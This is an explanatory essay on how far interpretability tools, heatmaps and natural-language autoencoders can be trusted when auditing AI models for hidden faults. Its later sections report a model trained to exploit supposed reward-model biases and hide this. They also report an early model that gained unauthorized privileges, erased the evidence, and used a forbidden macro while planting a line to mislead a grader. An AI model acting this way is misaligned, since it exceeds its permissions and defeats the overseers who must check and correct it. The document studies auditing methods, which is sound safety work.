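In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) kept the target model fixed and changed the explainer's training data. The target model recognized 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. The explainer learned to predict the model's output from objects that people had labelled in images, and the objects with the most weight became the explanation. The researchers trained the explainer on two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The table shows the top concepts for three kinds of scene.

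| Scene | Explainer trained on ADE20k | Explainer trained on Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

The model was the same in both columns, so the explainer's data accounts for the dog appearing only in the Pascal explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is how common each object is. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Someone who saw only the Pascal explanations might suspect that the model uses dogs as a shortcut for recognizing cornfields.

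Labels for single neurons were no more stable. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two collections. One was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Both labels could be right, since a neuron can respond to more than one thing, but the neurons usually scored too low on the other collection's label for the method to have accepted it.

The researchers also fitted two directions in the model's activations to each of 32 concepts, like probes, using one collection for each direction. The directions generally detected their concepts well in the collection they came from. But the two directions for the same concept had an average similarity of less than 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend training explainers on data that resembles the target model's training data. That is sensible for a scene classifier, but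 an outside auditor of a commercial language model may not know what data it was trained on.

### Starting an NLA from false summaries

NLAs may depend on their data in a similar way, because their training starts from summaries that Claude wrote. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases. In 2026, another group tested how long such biases last by training several NLAs for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, changing only what the summaries said.

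In one version, every summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage. The NLA learned to end its explanations the same way, but joint training with the reconstructor eliminated the sentence within 100 steps. In another version, Claude expressed a love of Carthage throughout each summary. Carthage then appeared in 9% of explanations after 100 steps of joint training and 0.6% after 200. The researchers think it disappeared because explanations have a limited length, and words about Carthage took up space without helping the reconstructor.

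False statements lasted much longer. In a third version, Claude had to write statements that were related to the text but untrue. Its summary of an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, said the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages. The table compares the resulting NLA with an ordinary one. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the claims were true of the text and gave partial credit.

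| Measure | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary one, although 99.3% of its claims were wrong about the text. The researchers call these claims "implausible" rather than false because a claim that is wrong about the text could conceivably be right about the model's computation. An auditor with both NLAs would have received conflicting explanations, and the FVE would barely have helped the auditor choose between them.

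The researchers suggest two ways false text could support good reconstruction. A few true details may supply most of the information the reconstructor uses. Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, even when told to make every statement false, and an NLA trained only on the part of each summary about the final token reached an FVE of 0.67. Alternatively, the false claims may vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn, which would make them a private code. Either explanation fits the Carthage results, because praise for Carthage unrelated to the text carries no information about the activation.

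The experiment used a small, fairly old model and relatively little data. Even the ordinary NLA was much less accurate than the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which got 64% of themes and 24% of details right. A better NLA might depend less on its starting point. But the results show that joint training can't be relied on to correct a bias in the summaries, because it removes content that doesn't help the reconstructor, and a false claim can help.

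### Can explanations expose an unknown shortcut?

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) kept the explanation methods fixed and changed the target model's data. In one task, the model estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. To plant a shortcut, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. Other versions used a striped pattern or a blurred background instead.

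To check that the model had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to images it had classified into other age groups. They counted a model as using the shortcut if the tag changed its prediction to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time, and as clean if no planted signal did so more than 10% of the time.

The researchers then compared heatmaps, which show how much each part of an image mattered, and scored their similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. The table gives the results with the tag for two of the four methods they tried.

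| Comparison | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, compared with an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean model on tagged images, compared with the same ideal heatmap | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model and clean model on untagged images | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the methods could confirm a shortcut the researchers already knew about. The second shows that the methods tended to give false alarms, since the heatmaps also marked the tag somewhat when the model ignored it. For the blurred background, none of the methods worked reliably even when the researchers knew what to look for.

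The last row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and has only ordinary images. With Guided Backprop, the two models' heatmaps looked much the same. With Integrated Gradients they differed, but this would probably not help the auditor, because auditors usually have no clean model to compare with, and Watson and colleagues' results suggest that two clean models could differ too.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a model that identified dog breeds. When the model used a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. So explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. The only group with a median of 2 had received a warning about possible shortcuts and an explanation that named the suspected signal and gave it a score.

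Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, suspected that the explanations contained more information than people could see, so they replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each kind of planted signal, they trained 100 target models with the shortcut and 100 without it. The classifier learned to tell the two groups apart using explanations from 70 models in each, and its score was its accuracy on the remaining 60 models. Because it was tested on new models, it couldn't succeed just by learning accidental differences between one pair.

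On images of simple three-dimensional shapes, the classifier identified shortcut models from their heatmaps with 99% to 100% accuracy. It did almost as well on images from an unrelated class without the planted signal, where the heatmaps had no obvious sign of a shortcut. On flat shapes, its accuracy was 72% to 83%.

These results are compatible with Adebayo and colleagues' findings, because an explanation can contain information that a person can't notice. But they don't give auditors a way to find unknown shortcuts. The classifier learned from 140 models that the researchers had already sorted, and each test included only one kind of shortcut. An auditor with one finished model and no idea what is wrong with it has no comparable set of models to train on. Artificial shapes may also be much easier than X-rays.

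### From strange replies to faulty training data

Explanations in words can help where heatmaps don't, because they may suggest what kind of fault to look for. During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts of this behavior, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish.

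In each case, the NLA's text referred to the language long before the model used it, and hardly ever referred to other foreign languages. It described the model as suspecting that the user wasn't a native English speaker. The word "vodka" in the Russian transcript doesn't seem to have been the cue, because references to Russian appeared before it and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne".

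If the explainer simply tended to mention Russian, it would have done so in the other transcripts too. The researchers therefore looked for a cause in the target model's training data. They suspected that some examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, which would reward the model for guessing a user's "real" language from slight clues. They searched the data and found such examples.

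The NLA's text was a clue about where to look, but the faulty examples are much better evidence, since anyone with access to the data can check them. Finding the examples doesn't quite prove that they caused the behaviour. A stronger test would be to train the model without them and see whether both the foreign replies and the NLA's early references to other languages disappear.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

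Agreement between explainers can also mislead, because some methods perform the same calculation. Koenen and Wright note that two well-known feature-scoring methods, gradient times input and the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation, give identical results on networks built from ReLUs, a very common type of unit. Running the second method on such a network adds no information.

Two different verbalizers that started as copies of the same target model share its general knowledge and may make the same guesses, such as inferring a person's country from their name. NLAs for different models can also share habits if they were trained on the same data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, trained their NLAs for three Claude models on identical data, with all the summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5.

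A made-up calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two explainers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree they are right in

$$\frac{0.49}{0.49 + 0.09} \approx 84\%$$

of cases. Now suppose that a bias in their shared training data makes both of them wrong on the same 20% of questions, and that their other errors are independent. Each is still right 70% of the time overall. But both are now right 61% of the time and both wrong 21% of the time, so their agreement is correct in only about 74% of cases. The second explainer has added very little.

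Agreement counts for more when the explainers differ in their base model, training data and method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between their NLAs' explanations and the components of sparse autoencoders. This is better evidence than agreement between two NLAs would be, because sparse autoencoders aren't trained on Claude's summaries. But the components tend to represent broad concepts, so they can support the general theme of an NLA's explanation without confirming its specific claims.

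The NLAs trained on ordinary and false summaries show how hard it is to make explainers independent. For a text about fitness training that broke off partway through the word "exercise", both correctly reported that it ended in "exer", although nearly everything else they wrote was wrong. Both had learned from summaries that quoted the end of the text correctly, so even this correct agreement came partly from shared training. Running both explainers on a model that lacks the suspected behaviour would expose a shared habit, as with a recurring claim.

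## When a wrong or silent explainer gives false reassurance

A wrong explanation is most dangerous when it leads an auditor to stop looking for faults. If an auditor runs an explainer on a new model before release and finds no sign of a fault, how reassuring that is depends on how often the explainer reveals faults that exist.

### What silence is worth

In an invented example, one model in ten has a certain fault. The auditor believes that the explainer detects the fault in 60% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm for 5% of the models that don't. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 models if the auditor were right, and what would happen if the detection rate were really 10%.

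| Outcome | Detection rate 60% | Detection rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, warning | 60 | 10 |
| Sound, false alarm | 45 | 45 |
| Faulty, no warning | 40 | 90 |
| Sound, no warning | 855 | 855 |
| Share of models without a warning that are faulty | 4.5% | 9.5% |

With a prior risk $p$, a detection rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the risk that remains after silence is

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

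The explainer's silence has cut the risk of a fault only from 10% to 9.5%, but the auditor thinks it is now 4.5%. If releasing a faulty model costs 15 times as much as an investigation that would find the fault, the investigation is worth doing whenever the risk is above 1/15, or 6.7%. The auditor would therefore skip an investigation that is worth doing.

The explainer's output wouldn't reveal the mistake. The weaker explainer gives 55 warnings instead of 105, and the auditor could easily take the lower count as good news about the models. If the detection rate were 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, the auditor would learn nothing from silence, and the risk would stay at 10%.

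How much an explainer's silence should reassure an auditor therefore depends on its measured detection rate, and a small test measures that rate imprecisely. If an explainer catches six of ten planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 26% to 88%. The risk of a fault after silence could then be anywhere from 1.4% to 8%. The rate also applies only to the kind of fault tested. None of the NLA explanations that Denamganaï collected just before an answer mentioned a hint, so an auditor should not change their opinion when those NLAs don't mention one.

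An auditor can also miss a fault by reading too few of the explanations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that a model suspected it was being tested, they read explanations at 50 random tokens of each response. Suppose a response has 5,000 tokens and a fault would show at only ten of them. A sample of 50 would include none of the ten about 90% of the time, so the auditor would usually miss the fault even if the explainer always revealed it at those tokens.

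Bazzani and Mossing tried to cover long transcripts with fewer NLA descriptions by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and having the NLA describe the average. This made secret words harder to find, because the NLA mentions them mostly at the start of the model's turn and averaging dilutes the signal. It made fabricated information easier to find, until the stretch became longer than the fabricated passage. A change that raises a tool's detection rate for one fault can therefore lower it for another.

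### Whether people notice the warning

An explainer that reveals a fault doesn't help if the reader overlooks it. If the auditor in the example acted on only half of the warnings, true or false, the effective detection rate would be 30% and the risk after an uneventful audit would be about 7.4%. Most studies of this step involve people who use AI advice to make decisions, rather than auditors of language models.

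The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial that Jabbour and colleagues published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023. They asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with respiratory failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. An AI model rated the likelihood of pneumonia and two other causes. Half the clinicians also received heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that the model relied on. Some ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and others from deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points.

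| AI model | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps may have helped slightly with the biased models, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left more than a third of the harm the biased models caused.

This result is worrying because the heatmaps were good warnings. For the model biased by age, they highlighted bone, which becomes less dense in old age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. In Jabbour's view, a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. US regulators had asked developers to make their models' logic transparent so that clinicians could review it, which assumes that clinicians would recognize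 bad reasoning when they saw it.

Explanations in words have a similar weakness. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also received a written explanation, and some received two further assessments from the system, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details.

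| Addition to the advice | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| No separate assessments | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate assessments | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations improved the participants' decisions by about three percentage points because they made people follow the advice more often, and the advice was usually right. They didn't help people recognize wrong advice. Even the best of the four groups was right only 66.9% of the time, so its members would have done better by always following the system.

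Such a gain depends on how often the advice is correct. The separate assessments made people 4.9 points more likely to follow correct advice and 6.1 points less likely to reject wrong advice. If those effects stayed the same, the assessments would reduce accuracy whenever the system was right less than about 55% of the time. In a safety audit, the most important cases are those where the reassuring verdict is wrong.

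The participants also put too much weight on agreement. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the two assessments agreed. People who could see that the assessments agreed still followed the advice more often, while people who could see a conflict behaved no differently from those who couldn't. An auditor with two explainers could make the same mistakes.

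Other recent studies mostly fit this pattern, though some are small or only descriptive:

- In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), some participants had made the right choice before they received wrong advice. Those without experience of AI switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time when the advice came with a text explanation. Those with experience were most vulnerable to bar charts, and switched 59.0% of the time.
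- In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants said they used the explanations 55.5% of the time when the AI was right and 48.1% when it was wrong. Some did catch errors, partly by comparing the explanation with the evidence.
- *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found no sign that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, but with only 27 participants it could easily have missed a real difference.

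Some positive results come from studies that didn't test what happens when the AI is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers tested only cases where the AI's advice was correct.

The effect of an explanation may depend on its kind. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of medical images. In several studies, explanations that used similar cases or medical concepts improved both clinicians' opinions of the system and their decisions. Explanations that marked important regions, as heatmaps do, more often improved opinions, with less clear effects on decisions. The reviewers consider the evidence fragile overall.

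None of these experiments tested people who read NLA explanations. Professional auditors have more time than a doctor with a patient, and they are looking for faults. But the fact-checkers could compare an explanation with the evidence, which an auditor reading a claim about a model's motives usually can't do. Using an AI agent as the reader doesn't remove the problem, since an NLA made one of the three agents in the CHIVE experiment considerably less accurate.

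### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

Even a well-measured average score can mislead if the explainer works worse for some people than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues examined explainers that imitate a complicated classifier with a simple one in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022). The classifiers predicted income, success in the bar exam, death in intensive care and reoffending. They measured fidelity, which is how well the simple model's answers match the classifier's, and compared each group's fidelity with the average.

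Suppose an explainer matches the classifier for 94% of 900 people in one group and 74% of 100 people in another. Its average fidelity is a reassuring 92%, but its fidelity for the smaller group is 18 points lower. Real gaps were sometimes this large. When LIME explained a neural network's predictions about the bar exam, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below average. For predictions about income, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women. The gaps were much smaller when the classifier was simple. The affected group wasn't always the smallest, so an auditor can't safely guess which one it is.

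Differences in fidelity can make an unfair classifier look fair. Let $E$ be the simple model, $B$ the classifier, and the gap the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that

$$\text{gap}_E - \text{gap}_B = \bar r_1 - \bar r_0,$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average values of $E(x) - B(x)$ in the two groups. For example, a classifier might approve loans for 60% of men and 40% of women, while the simple model that explains it approves 58% and 50%. The errors are −2 points for men and +10 for women, a difference of −12, so a real gap of 20 points appears as 8. Someone who checked only the explanation would think the classifier much fairer than it is.

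The researchers then simulated law-school admissions in which people relied on such explanations. Decisions were worse for disadvantaged groups when the explanations were less fair. Retraining LIME with extra weight on the cases it had first got wrong narrowed the gaps for the neural networks on three of the four datasets, but didn't close them. It made no difference on the reoffending dataset.

The problem may lie in the data or the classifier rather than the explainer. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, 2024) varied the data behind the classifier in simulations. Gaps between groups grew when the training data lacked part of the range for one group, when a feature predicted the outcome differently in the two groups, and when the classifier did not have a variable that mattered. Improving the explainer alone may not fix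 gaps that arise in these ways.

These results concern simple explainers and tables of personal data, but averages can mislead for verbalizers too. For example, a detection rate measured on English conversations may overstate the rate for transcripts in other languages or for long coding tasks.

### What an explainer adds to an audit

Despite these risks, there is some good evidence that explainers help auditors find faults they would otherwise miss. The main trial was based on an exercise in which one team at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden defect and four other teams investigated it without knowing what the defect was. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the investigation with AI agents in place of the human teams.

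The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. It had been through two stages of training:

1. It read invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 errors supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models like recipes that contain chocolate, for example, and dislike advice to see a doctor.
2. The researchers trained it to act on 47 of these supposed preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

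An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated. To succeed, it had to establish that the target model knew these errors were a documented phenomenon and was exploiting them. Finding the odd habits was not enough. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, ran the NLA over the reply and found a phrase like "known reward model biases".

Anthropic reported that agents without the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the NLA, up from less than 3% without it. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any version of the trial.

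But the NLA didn't help when agents could search only the data from the first stage, where they found the Oxford documents almost immediately. It also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found. Similarly, in AuditBench, tools that read internal states helped with some planted behaviours but not with others.

The conditions were also fairly favourable. The NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the false study, although an auditor could do the same with a real model. More importantly, the researchers took activations from the layer where earlier work had found a component for reward-model errors. An auditor who doesn't know the fault can't choose the layer this way, and could pick a later one where the NLAs' explanations included only individual habits.

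The trial didn't include a sound model, so it doesn't provide a false-alarm rate. If that rate were 5% and the detection rate 15%, a warning would raise a 10% risk to 25%, while the absence of one would lower it only to 9%. Running an explainer like this is useful because it may find a problem, but if it finds nothing, the audit is barely more reassuring than no audit.

### Readings in system cards

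In 2026, Anthropic used such readings in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. Some of the readings were alarming. Bazzani and Mossing describe an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that devised a way to gain unauthorized privileges and then removed the evidence. The NLA's text described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. The same model was told not to use macros, but it used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA's text described the line as a trick to mislead a grader.

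An auditor can see from the transcript that these things happened, and the NLA adds a claim about why. If that claim is false, the model has still broken its instructions, and the auditor has probably lost only some time.

A reassuring claim is riskier because it can end an investigation. *Would this change your answer?* quotes a recent system card's claim that "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". The paper's researchers, several of whom developed NLAs, point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate. The NLA's text doesn't test that. It could accurately describe what the model represented even if that representation had no effect on what the model did. Auditors also often take such readings after the model has acted, and its view of a past action may differ from the intention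 behind it.

A test would have to change only the model's view of the bypass. An auditor could add a sentence to the prompt saying that the bypass is forbidden and rerun the task many times. If bypasses fell from 40% of runs to 2%, the reassuring account would look much more plausible, and if they fell only to 38%, it would look wrong. But the new sentence is also an instruction, so a large fall might show only that the model obeys explicit prohibitions. The researchers acknowledge that it is often hard to design an edit that isolates the supposed cause.

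Since none of the explainers in CHIVE improved predictions of what such edits would do, the researchers regard causal claims based on these tools as no more than suggestive. They nevertheless think the tools are worth using, for several reasons:

- Most of the behaviours in their experiment were simple, such as coding mistakes. A model may represent something like deceiving a grader more distinctly, which would make it easier for an explainer to describe.
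- Learning that a model represents concealment, or suspects a test, can be valuable even if nobody knows whether it affected the model's behaviour.
- Auditors can concentrate on unusually specific or surprising output, which may be more informative than the average output in the experiment.
- No other method provides this kind of evidence about internal states.

These are good reasons to keep looking at the output, but the first and third are still conjectures. The researchers say that finding no benefit where causes are simple and easy to check is not encouraging for cases where causes are complex or hard to check. They note that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript, so a reader can't tell how much the explainer added. They suggest that future reports separate what was visible in the transcript from what only the explainer revealed.

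Readers outside the field may give these readings more weight than the developers do. Šekrst and Geld contrast the careful technical paper on NLAs with Anthropic's public announcement, subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". In the announcement, Anthropic does warn that explanations can be wrong and says it looks for independent support before fully trusting them. But news reports soon described NLAs as revealing what models really think, so Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators may take a missing explanation as exoneration.

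By the earlier formula, silence reduces the risk to zero only if the detection rate is 100%, so anyone who treats silence as exoneration is assuming that rate. In the auditing trial, agents with an NLA missed the hidden motivation at least 85% of the time, although it was present in every run. A regulator who reads that an NLA found no sign of a hidden goal should therefore ask how often it has found hidden goals that were present.
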